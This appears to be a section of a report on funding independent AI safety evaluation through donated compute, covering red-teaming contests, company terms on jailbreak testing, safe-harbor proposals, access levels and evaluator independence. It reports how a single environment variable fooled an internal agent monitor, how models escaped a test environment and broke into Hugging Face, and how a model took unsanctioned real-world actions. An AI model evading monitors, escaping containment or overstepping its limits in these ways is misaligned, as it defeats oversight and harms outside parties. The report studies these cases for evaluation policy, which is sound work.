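Later competitions have been larger or more specialised. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with cash prizes and UK AISI backing, held on Gray Swan Arena, a commercial red-teaming site unrelated to Chatbot Arena. Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. In one example, a user persuaded a medical assistant to look up and disclose another patient's records. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. Most agents broke most of the rules being tested within 10 to 100 attempts, so a low success rate per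 attempt gave little protection against a persistent attacker.

Keeping people involved is harder than getting them to register. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box, two companies that organise security testing and training. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. Participants did better at making a model produce forbidden output (82.5%) than at extracting protected data (74.6%). About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. A pool that needs difficult attacks would therefore probably rely on a minority of its volunteers.

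These percentages depend on the participants' skill as well as the models' resistance. If a new model resists 99% of attacks at one event and an older model resisted 97% at another, the new model may be safer, or the people attacking it may have been less skilled. Running the same attacks on both models gives a fairer comparison. Gray Swan Arena adds successful attacks to public benchmarks, and volunteers' machines could run them on each new open-weight model. If each of 60,000 attacks needed only one 500-token answer, a home card generating 400 tokens a second would finish in about 21 hours. Attacks on agents would take longer. All of these attacks become less useful once developers have trained their models to resist them.

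### What safety testing shares with these projects

The chess projects had several advantages that AI safety testing has only in part.

| Project | Open software | Cheap trials | Objective result | Little need for secrecy | Steady support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL | Mostly free or on public sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few volunteers since the mid-2000s |
| Fishtest | Yes | About a minute of processor time | Yes | Yes | Donated processors since 2013 |
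| Galaxy Zoo | Not needed, since people judge images | Yes, a few clicks | No, it relies on consensus | Yes | Volunteers, with scientists running it |
| Arena | Many models are closed | Free for voters, but someone pays to run the models | No, it records preferences | Only partly, since developers can train on its data | Customers and investors |
| Public red teaming | Many models are closed | Attempts are cheap, but skilled time is scarce | Sometimes, as with a hidden flag | Only partly, since new attacks can be misused | Sponsors, one event at a time |
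| AI safety testing | Open-weight models only | Short prompts, but not long agent runs | Some abilities, but not most advice | Often not | Not yet |

The most important difference between chess testing and AI safety evaluation may be the need for secrecy. Safety questions lose much of their value once they leak. CCRL's testers can publish all their games, because a developer who trains a program to do well in them makes it better at chess, which is what CCRL wants to measure.

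Money matters less when the tests are cheap to run. CCRL has lasted without a large budget because its members enjoy computer chess and already own the computers. Arena had to pay for expensive models and a popular website, and it became a company.

The most promising approach for volunteers is therefore a small CCRL-style group that tests open-weight models when they are released, uses fixed settings and automatic grading, and publishes complete records. To test closed models, the group would still need money for API use and the developers' permission.

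## Do AI companies' terms allow adversarial testing on donated access?

OpenAI and Anthropic let ordinary customers run benchmarks on their models. Customers who want to break a model's safeguards need the company's permission, regardless of who pays for the account. Both companies also limit who may use an account, so some ways of donating access would violate their rules even if every test question were harmless.

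Everyone who uses an AI company's models must follow its usage policy. People with a subscription such as ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro also agree to consumer terms, while API customers accept a separate business contract. The companies revise these documents often. OpenAI's current usage policy took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' terms.

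### Which tests the companies permit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow customers to use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking" but prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards. OpenAI doesn't define safety testing or explain what makes it solicited. Presumably an invitation to a red-teaming exercise would count and an unanswered email would not. The phrase could also refer to using OpenAI's models to test someone else's system, but it comes just before the ban on circumventing OpenAI's safeguards, which suggests that it covers tests of OpenAI's models.

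Suppose a volunteer sends 1,000 harmful requests to find out how many the model refuses. This is unsolicited safety testing on a strict reading of OpenAI's terms, but a looser reading would make it a benchmark, because the volunteer asks plain questions and doesn't try to get around refusals. The wording doesn't settle this, so a pool should ask OpenAI in writing before it starts.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from intentionally bypassing guardrails without prior authorization, including "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Its examples are jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads). Plain harmful requests are again a grey area, because a tester bypasses nothing when Claude refuses but has instructed it to produce harmful output when it complies. Anthropic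 does say that being blocked is not in itself a sign of a violation.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming or customer-service tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse | Probably | Probably |
| Plain harmful requests, to count refusals | Unclear | Unclear |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Only with an exception | Only with prior authorization |
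| Hacking exercises on the tester's own machines | Probably | Yes, but safeguards may block some steps |

Anthropic bans using Claude to design or plan biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, however the tester words the question, and its policy has no general exception for tests. Anthropic also bans "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, so whether a tester could study how Claude responds to hours of insults would depend on whether Anthropic thought the insults were needed.

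Anthropic allows security research on systems that the tester owns. A capture-the-flag exercise in the pool's own sandbox should therefore be acceptable, but real-time safeguards may stop Claude partway through. The score then reflects the model and its safeguards together, so it measures what an ordinary customer could do but not what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. To measure that, a tester can apply for access with adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or a similar programme for the life sciences.

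These restrictions don't apply to an open-weight model on the tester's own machine, where there is no account for a company to close. The model's licence still applies, but some licences are permissive. Qwen3-32B's Apache 2.0 licence, for example, lets anyone use and modify the model for any purpose, including adversarial testing. A coordinator that sends copies to volunteers has to include the licence.

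### Who may use an account, a key or a credit

The rules on donated access are mostly about accounts. The table compares the two companies' consumer terms, usage policies and rules on credits. The entry for OpenAI's API keys comes from OpenAI's May 2025 contract for business customers. A new version replaced it on January 1, 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), so a pool should check the current wording.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
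|---|---|---|
| May a subscriber share a login? | No | No |
| May a customer hand over an API key? | No, under the May 2025 contract | No, under the consumer terms |
| May a script run on a consumer subscription? | Not to extract output automatically | Only where Anthropic explicitly permits it |
| May a service pass on other people's requests? | Direct access for third parties needs approval | Only through authorized means |
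| How long do prepaid credits last? | One year, unless OpenAI specifies otherwise | One year |

Bans on scripts make a subscription much less useful to a tester. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers from extracting output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access through bots or scripts except with an API key or explicit permission. A donor who pays $20 a month for a chatbot therefore can't give the unused part of the subscription to a testing program that runs overnight.

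OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) prohibit customers from transferring, selling, giving away or trading credits, and a customer who tries can lose both the credits and the account. However, OpenAI has recently begun to allow one kind of gift. According to *Gifting credits in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro subscribers can buy new credits and send someone a link to claim them, but they still can't transfer credits they already have.

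These gifts would help a testing pool very little. They go only to personal ChatGPT accounts, not to Business or Enterprise workspaces, and pay for ChatGPT features such as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The giver and the recipient must use the same billing currency, so a donor who pays in euros can't send a gift to a tester who pays in dollars. The gifts could support one person who studies Codex by hand, but a large automated benchmark needs API access.

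### Lending logins

Both companies clearly prohibit the simplest way to pool access, which would be for volunteers to give the coordinator their passwords. Anthropic also holds subscribers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, so a volunteer could be blamed for a jailbreak that a stranger wrote. The stranger might also be able to read the volunteer's private conversations.

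Lending an API key exposes less, but it also breaks the rules. OpenAI's May 2025 contract banned customers from buying, selling or transferring keys "from, to, or with a third party". A donor would do better to give the evaluator money to buy its own access.

### Volunteers testing on their own accounts

Volunteers can instead keep their passwords and send the prompts themselves. With consumer subscriptions, they would have to type or paste each one by hand. If 100 volunteers split 1,000 permitted prompts and spend two minutes on each, every volunteer needs 20 minutes. Trying each prompt eight times would take every volunteer two hours and 40 minutes. That is feasible once or twice a year, but nobody could reproduce Kapoor and colleagues' 21,730 agent rollouts this way.

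The results would also depend on the consumer product, not just the model. For example, one volunteer may have saved personal preferences, and another may have turned on web search. A coordinator could ask everyone to use the same settings but couldn't easily check that they had.

In the most promising version of the design, volunteers run scripts on their own API accounts, so none of them has to share a key. But each volunteer has to set up billing and pay for the requests, and the coordinator still has to prove that the transcripts are genuine. It would usually be simpler for the volunteers to send the coordinator their money.

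Another possible route is "Sign in with ChatGPT". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow developers to add it to a tool so that users can connect their accounts, including certain features, without revealing a password. If OpenAI let a testing tool use a volunteer's plan this way, a pool could collect spare subscription capacity with the company's agreement. Volunteers may have to share their name, email address and information about their ChatGPT usage, so this would not suit people who want to stay anonymous.

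Anthropic is stricter, and names services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions" as an example of unauthorized access. A pool comparing GPT and Claude might therefore need two systems for its volunteers, and it would be comparing OpenAI's consumer product with Anthropic's API model.

### Donors funding one evaluator

When donors pay one evaluator, which buys API access in its own name, nobody has to share a login or transfer credits. Of the designs that need no special arrangement with the AI companies, this one fits their account rules best. But pooling donations doesn't change the permission the evaluator needs to test jailbreaks.

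The evaluator should keep most donations as cash and buy credits only as it needs them. Credits normally expire after a year at both companies, and Anthropic's *Credit Terms* make them non-refundable. The evaluator could also lose its prepaid balance if its account were closed. Buying all $356,000 of requests for ten models at once would put the full amount at risk, while buying a month's worth at a time would limit the amount at risk to about $30,000.

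A service called opub already funds AI use through donations, although for writing software. Kellen, in *Launching opub*, describes how it works:

1. A maintainer, someone who looks after a piece of open-source software, registers the project and proves that they run it.
2. Donors pay into that project's balance.
3. The maintainer creates a key with a spending limit and uses it to run any of more than 30 models, including versions of Claude and GPT.
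4. The spending appears in a public ledger on the project's page.

To attract projects, opub offered the first 20 eligible projects $50 of model use each. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a rollout, $50 would pay for 27 rollouts.

A testing pool could copy the spending limits. If someone steals a key with a $50 limit, the pool loses at most $50. Giving each test its own key would also keep a faulty agent from using up the year's budget by repeating a command all night.

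The ledger is less suitable, because opub deliberately does not observe prompts or answers. A maintainer can start an agent through opub's own software to show donors which project and agent their money paid for, but donors still can't see what the maintainer typed or what the model replied. This protects maintainers' privacy, and donors can judge the work by looking at the project's software. Donors to an evaluation need more evidence, because a ledger could show that the evaluator had spent $500 on tokens but not that it had run the promised tests. The evaluator would therefore have to keep full transcripts as well.

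OpenAI's new rule on intermediaries may also affect anyone who copies opub. Since November 20, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for a service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". opub appears to be such a service, and a pool that gave capped keys to ten small testing groups would also appear to be one. A pool that gave each group money for its own OpenAI account would avoid the problem but would have less control over the spending.

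The rule exempts applications that use a model only to power their features. A coordinator's program that sends a fixed list of questions and displays the scores might qualify. If volunteers could type their own prompts into it, they would be using the model directly, so the coordinator should assume that it needs approval.

### Permission from the company

A pool needs permission to test jailbreaks under any of these designs. OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, based on who they are, what they propose to do, what precautions they will take and how they will comply. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A non-profit with permission to test jailbreaks therefore could not assume that its 200 volunteers had permission too, or that the same exception let it test whether a model would help with cyberattacks.

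Public donations can pay for tests that a company authorizes, so the evaluator doesn't need free credits. But the company still decides who gets permission. Many AI companies run researcher access programmes, which give selected outsiders permission and sometimes credits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. Applicants without such contacts might never hear back.

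This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, and it predates the current programmes. Still, a new pool would have no reputation and few contacts, so an overworked review team might leave its application until last.

### What happens to the questions

Another disadvantage of consumer accounts is that test questions can end up in training data. OpenAI may train its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic also lets consumers opt out, but still trains on conversations it flags for safety review.

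Safety filters are meant to flag adversarial prompts. If volunteers send 1,000 harmful requests through Claude Pro accounts, some may be flagged and enter Anthropic's training data, even if every volunteer has opted out. Later models' scores on those requests would then be less informative.

API customers have better protection. OpenAI promised in its May 2025 contract not to use their content to develop or improve its services unless they agreed. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic made a similar promise in its June 2025 commercial terms not to train on API customers' content. The API is therefore a much better choice for a tester who wants to reuse questions next year.

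### Publishing the results

Neither company's usage policy prohibits publishing test results, and many groups publish scores for both companies' models. A few of the other terms could cause unexpected problems.

Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm of any type, "including reputational harms". A volunteer who posts an alarming answer from Claude could plausibly cause reputational harm. Anthropic may never have meant the clause to cover research, and using it against an honest tester would attract bad publicity. But a volunteer can't be sure from the text that publishing is safe.

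A jailbreak also makes ownership of the answers less certain. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of what the model writes for them. Anthropic gives consumers whatever rights it has in the answers only if they comply with its terms, so a tester who broke those terms to get an answer might not receive the rights to it.

The "No Publicity" clause in OpenAI's May 2025 API contract barred each side from naming the other on its website or making any public statement about their relationship without written permission. Read literally, this would stop a customer from listing OpenAI on a leaderboard, though that was almost certainly not the intention. The clause could matter more when an evaluator wants to disclose that it received free credits or that OpenAI suspended its account. Readers need both facts to judge a test's independence, so a pool should get permission to disclose them before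 it accepts any special access.

### When testing looks like distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies try to stop rivals from distilling their models, and their rules also affect people who only want to run tests.

Anthropic bans the use of Claude's outputs to train any AI model without prior authorization. OpenAI's ban applies only to models meant as alternatives to or substitutes for its own. Customers may not copy answers from OpenAI's models to train such a model, or use OpenAI's models to write its training tasks or grading schemes, score its answers during training, or choose its training data. The ban applies even if somebody else trains the model, and it covers evaluation outputs that someone later uses or supplies for training.

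This could restrict several ordinary parts of a testing programme. For example, Shi and colleagues saved money by training a small program on past transcripts to predict whether an agent would succeed. OpenAI's rule seems to allow this, because nobody would use that program in place of GPT-6. Anthropic's wording covers any AI model, so a pool that wanted to train the predictor on Claude's transcripts would need to ask Anthropic for permission.

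Publishing complete transcripts is a harder case. Suppose a pool posts 100,000 of them so that outsiders can check its work, and a rival of OpenAI downloads them to use as training data. The rival would be breaking the rule, but OpenAI could argue that the pool had supplied the material. The pool could ask readers to agree, before downloading, not to train on the transcripts. That would make the results slightly harder to check, and it probably wouldn't stop a determined rival.

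Using a model to grade answers raises the same issue. If a pool used GPT-6 to score an open-weight model's answers, and that model's developer then trained on the published scores, GPT-6's output would have been used to train a competitor's model. Grading with an open-weight model under a permissive licence would avoid this.

A coordinated test can also look like distillation while it is running. If 200 accounts, many of them new, each send 50 prompts from the same list in one evening, a company's monitoring system may mistake them for a rival that has spread its requests over many accounts to avoid attention. Repeated attempts strengthen the resemblance because the same prompts keep arriving from different people. Unlike a distiller, a tester has little use for answers to millions of different questions, but after the first 10,000 requests, the company can't know how many more will follow.

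Anthropic's rule on multiple accounts prohibits coordinating malicious activity across accounts. It also prohibits creating several accounts to avoid detection, get around guardrails or send similar inputs that otherwise break the policy. A hundred volunteers who openly send the same mathematics questions do not break this rule. If they send the same jailbreak without permission, they could be breaking both this rule and the separate rule on guardrails.

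The rule causes trouble for a pool that wants to use secret accounts to check whether a company treats the pool's known testing account differently. Opening new accounts for that purpose comes very close to creating them to avoid detection. It would be safer to ask a few existing customers to send permitted questions from their own accounts, under their own names.

### What a tester can lose

Anthropic says it may warn customers, slow or limit their use, suspend them or close their accounts if it suspects a violation. According to ConductAtlas, the explicit mention of warnings is new in the November version, which is a small improvement for testers who cross a line by mistake. OpenAI can also suspend or close accounts, and both companies accept appeals.

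Even a short suspension could ruin a test that depends on timing. If a pool plans to publish within a week of a model's release and an appeal takes ten days, the pool misses the date even if it wins. It can't legitimately switch to a volunteer's account in the meantime, because Anthropic prohibits getting around a ban with a different account or giving access to someone it has banned.

Longpre and colleagues write that companies have suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. They cite a 2024 article by the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, who had investigated whether image generators reproduced scenes from films. A few cases don't show how often suspensions happen, but they can change what other researchers are willing to try. Longpre's group found that researchers copied methods that others had already used without trouble,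 and sometimes chose milder attacks over more important ones.

A suspended volunteer would have little prospect of compensation. Anthropic limits its liability to consumers to $100 or what they paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. For a subscription of $20 a month, that is $120. OpenAI counts twelve months of payments, so the limit at the same price is $240. OpenAI also requires customers outside Europe to use private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. If it suspended 200 volunteers at once and they all filed claims through the same lawyers, the arbitration service would hear their cases in batches of up to 50.

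The volunteer could also owe the company money. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, individuals who break the rules are responsible for the company's losses, including legal fees. OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses and organizations. A lawsuit against a volunteer who sent ten test prompts seems very unlikely, but a pool that recruits members of the public should tell them about the clause before they start.

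### The proposal for a safe harbor

Security researchers faced similar risks for years when they looked for flaws in other people's software. Many companies now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that explains how to test their systems and report problems, and they promise not to sue anyone who follows it. In 2022 the US Department of Justice also announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

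Longpre and colleagues proposed extending this arrangement to AI. Their proposal has a legal part and a technical part:

- The legal safe harbor is a promise not to take action against good-faith testers who follow the company's disclosure policy.
- The technical safe harbor protects those testers' accounts from moderation and suspension.

Testers need protection from both lawsuits and account closures. A company can end a project by closing the account even if it has promised not to sue, and it could still threaten the account's owner with a lawsuit while leaving the account open.

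The hard part is deciding who counts as a good-faith tester. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could let trusted universities or non-profits authorize accounts. Alternatively, companies could keep that decision but give suspended researchers a clear explanation and a proper appeal. An appeal helps only after a researcher has been suspended, so authorization in advance would be far more useful to a pool that has to test every new release.

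More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) summarized the group's review of seven leading developers. None offered comprehensive protection for outside testers, although many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Some paid rewards for reporting security flaws, but few protected research on other kinds of harm.

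Much AI testing may fall outside the protections that security researchers have won. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's address has found a security flaw. A researcher who shows that the chatbot gives worse career advice to women has also found a real flaw, but may not be protected.

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, refused to exempt research on AI bias and other harms from US copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. The office reasoned largely that the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions, came from the companies' own terms and controls. An exemption would not have required any company to restore a suspended account.

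Bommasani and colleagues' 2025 report on frontier AI for California also recommended a safe harbor for outside evaluators. The state's frontier AI law, passed later that year, protects employees who report serious dangers but doesn't give outside testers equivalent protection.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as respecting personal data, avoiding serious risks to public safety and following the company's disclosure policy. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. But companies can set criteria for which evaluators get access, and the promise seems to protect only those evaluators, not everyone with an account.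 That would explain how OpenAI can make the promise and still ban unsolicited safety testing. A pool would probably have to apply for the protection.

### Why companies want to know who is testing

Companies have good reasons to be careful about allowing adversarial testing. A request for instructions to make a poison looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a poisoner, and an answer gives either of them the instructions. A poisoner can easily claim to be doing research, so a company that let anyone switch off moderation by making that claim would in effect have no moderation.

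Large anonymous pools make this worse. If one volunteer in 200 wants to misuse the harmful answers, a pool of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.995^500). A team of ten has a 5% chance, even without background checks. OpenAI's insistence on approving particular partners for particular uses is reasonable for tests of this kind.

Requiring permission is much less reasonable for most tests, whose answers would harm nobody. Testers should not need a background check to count how often a model refuses a rude joke or invents a legal case. Both companies could help testers a great deal by publishing a list of tests that need no permission, along with a form and a deadline for those that do. OpenAI could start by defining "unsolicited safety testing".

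Authorization through a university or non-profit seems the best compromise for the dangerous tests. The company would vet one organization, which would confirm each tester's identity, keep records and remove anyone who misused the access. A pool could seek that role or work under an institution that already had it. The pool would have to give up anonymous volunteers for these tests and pay someone to vet testers, but it might need only ten or twenty skilled people. The other donors could pay for the testers' requests without seeing the answers.

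## Would a donated pool be independent of the AI companies?

A donated pool could be largely independent of AI companies' money, choose its own tests and publish its findings. But it would still need the companies' cooperation to test closed models, no matter how many donors it had. METR, for example, accepts no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it could do its most revealing work only because the companies gave it access.

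### Access before release

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers also often have to share a single API connection with capped use. Suppose four testers share a connection that handles 400,000 tokens a minute, so each can use 100,000. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tasks eight times on one model takes about 2.2 billion tokens, which would take 15 days at that rate.

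Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. A tester who hopes to get access again has a reason to soften criticism, even if nobody asks for that.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make such arrangements easier to compare. Each level includes everything in the one before. The table adds an ordinary API account, which is what a pool could buy.

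| Access | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | Send prompts and read replies, with safeguards on | Public information | None |
| AL1 | Test versions without safety training, read the model's reasoning and turn off safety filters | The system prompt, dual-use topics in the training data and a list of safeguards | At least 20 working days |
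| AL2 | Retrain the model on their own data and see the probability of each token | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Examine and change the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only a week. The paper argues that companies could safely offer AL2 now.

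Token probabilities can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can see only the replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that opening at least once, while a tester with AL2 access can read its probability from a single request. That probability can help the tester decide what to examine further, although the first word doesn't determine what the rest of the answer will contain.

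Even AL1 offers much more than a pool could buy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and tested it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. A pool with an ordinary account would have had to test Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and might have seen none of these actions.

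Companies also have security reasons for limiting access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credits. The key worked only for public models, so the damage was limited. A stolen key to a model without safeguards would be far more dangerous, and a company would be right to worry about giving such a key to a loose network of volunteers.

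Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it and examine its internal calculations, as at AL3, although the developer may still keep the training data and internal reports private. This kind of testing can be cheap. One study supported by the computing cluster that the Center for AI Safety lends to researchers showed that a few hundred dollars of retraining could cut Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests to below 1%. Another project developed an automated way to bypass the safeguards of open-weight models, then found that it also worked on closed models, including GPT-4. Donated machines can therefore sometimes reveal weaknesses in models that they cannot run.

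### What evaluators learn inside a company

Some risks depend on how developers use AI in their own work, and testers can't assess these risks through an API. So in 2026 evaluators began working inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases.

In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored at all. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

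In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine data from the infrastructure. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

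Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work and produce a detailed public report at least every three months. Anthropic began a version of this in October, when it gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report predates that arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out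 of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A donated pool might not have discovered this by prompting Claude, however much compute it had.

METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers used the private report and extensive other non-public data. They agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Public benchmarks of programming ability can't measure how much a model speeds up work inside Anthropic.

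### Who controls what evaluators publish

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

Company vetoes can make the published record too favourable even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose 40 of 100 reviews are critical and companies block half of those. Readers then see 80 reviews, of which only 20, or 25%, are critical.

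The newer terms are better. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (Akinai, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis by the METR team now working in its offices. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). For the November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings relied significantly on the missing material, so readers could at least tell when they didn't have the full argument.

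Critics doubt that better terms are enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

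Access and friendships have not prevented METR from criticizing Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, although a more distant evaluator might have been harsher.

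A donated pool would avoid a contract with the AI companies, but its test designers might still have friends who work there. The people who can write good tests of dangerous abilities come from a small field, and many have worked with or alongside the developers. A pool should therefore publish its test designers' past employers, shareholdings and close personal ties to AI companies.

The pool would also have to guard against the opposite bias, toward alarming results. People who donate to AI testing are probably more worried about AI than average, and an alarming result would raise more money than a reassuring one. The pool could register each test before running it, including what would count as a failure, and publish every result. Donors could still argue about which tests to fund, but they couldn't hide the tests that a model passed.

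### The case for testing after release

Anyone with an API account can test a model once it is on sale, subject to the company's terms of service. Testers don't need an invitation or a confidentiality agreement, and the company has no right to read their report first.

Opening tests to more people also helps find flaws. If each team independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw, five invited teams have a 41% chance that at least one of them finds it, and 50 outside teams have a 99.5% chance. Real teams copy one another's methods, so the gain would be smaller. There would be no gain for something like the environment variable at Anthropic, which outsiders could not reach.

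Public testing is also a check on evaluators who work inside companies. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists don't have to rely on their judgement. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks this would make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent and harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Outside scientists also stand to gain less from fast AI progress than company employees, so they may weigh speed and safety differently.

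A pool could supply some of that scrutiny. If an evaluator inside a company reports that the released model refuses 99% of a certain kind of request, a pool with permission to test the model could check by writing and sending 1,000 new requests of that kind. About ten failures would support the claim, but 50 would be hard to explain by chance if the claim were true. The test takes little compute, can be repeated, and needs no secret information.

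But testing after release comes too late for some risks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing. A pool therefore can't replace evaluators inside the companies, and governments should not treat a good record in public tests as a reason to do without them.

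### Who pays the evaluators

METR is the best example of an evaluator that runs on donations. METR says its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract. It does not accept donations from frontier developers' employees or gifts made at their direction.

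Members of the public can already give to METR online, and METR says relying on a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. But large donors probably provide far more of its budget. METR's *Updates* list about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. A pool would need nearly 300,000 people giving $20 a month for a year to raise as much. At the same rate, the 1,480 donors in the earlier budget would raise about $355,000, or 0.5% of that amount.

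Philanthropic money can also depend on AI companies indirectly. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. It also reports that the next wave of philanthropic money, up to $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. If a foundation's donors hold shares in a developer, a damaging evaluation could reduce the wealth that pays for the next one. A ban on gifts from current employees does not solve this, because the money may come from founders, early investors or former employees.

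The UK institute is part of the government, so taxpayers fund it and no company can cut its budget. But ministers can cut it, and they may also want AI companies to invest in Britain. Public funding does not give the institute a right to see unreleased models, so it too has to stay on reasonable terms with developers.

The possible sources of support differ mainly in who could take them away:

| Support | Who can withdraw it | Main risk to independence |
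|---|---|---|
| Small donations | Thousands of people, one at a time | Favouring tests that attract attention |
| Foundation grants | A few grant-makers | Their priorities, and their donors' shares in AI companies |
| Company credits | The developer under test | Fear of losing the credits |
| Government funding | Ministers or legislators | Political and economic priorities |
| Fees from developers | The client | Wanting the client to return |
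| A levy on all developers | Legislators | Developers' influence over who gets the money |

Company credits look like the worst choice for a pool. They cost the developer less than their face value, but the tester would have to replace them at full price. If credits cover $300,000 of a $356,000 programme, the developer can stop most of the work by withdrawing them, even if the pool keeps all its cash. Accepting credits from several developers would help only a little, because OpenAI's credits can't pay for tests of Claude.

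A levy seems the most promising way to make developers pay. Each company would have to contribute regardless of what the evaluators found, and a public body would choose who received the money. Similarly, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges fees to the banks it examines. A levy on AI developers would require a new law, so a new pool can't rely on one.

Small donors protect a pool only if they provide a large share of its income. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of each contributor's share, and the inverse of that sum gives an effective number of donors:

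effective number of donors = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

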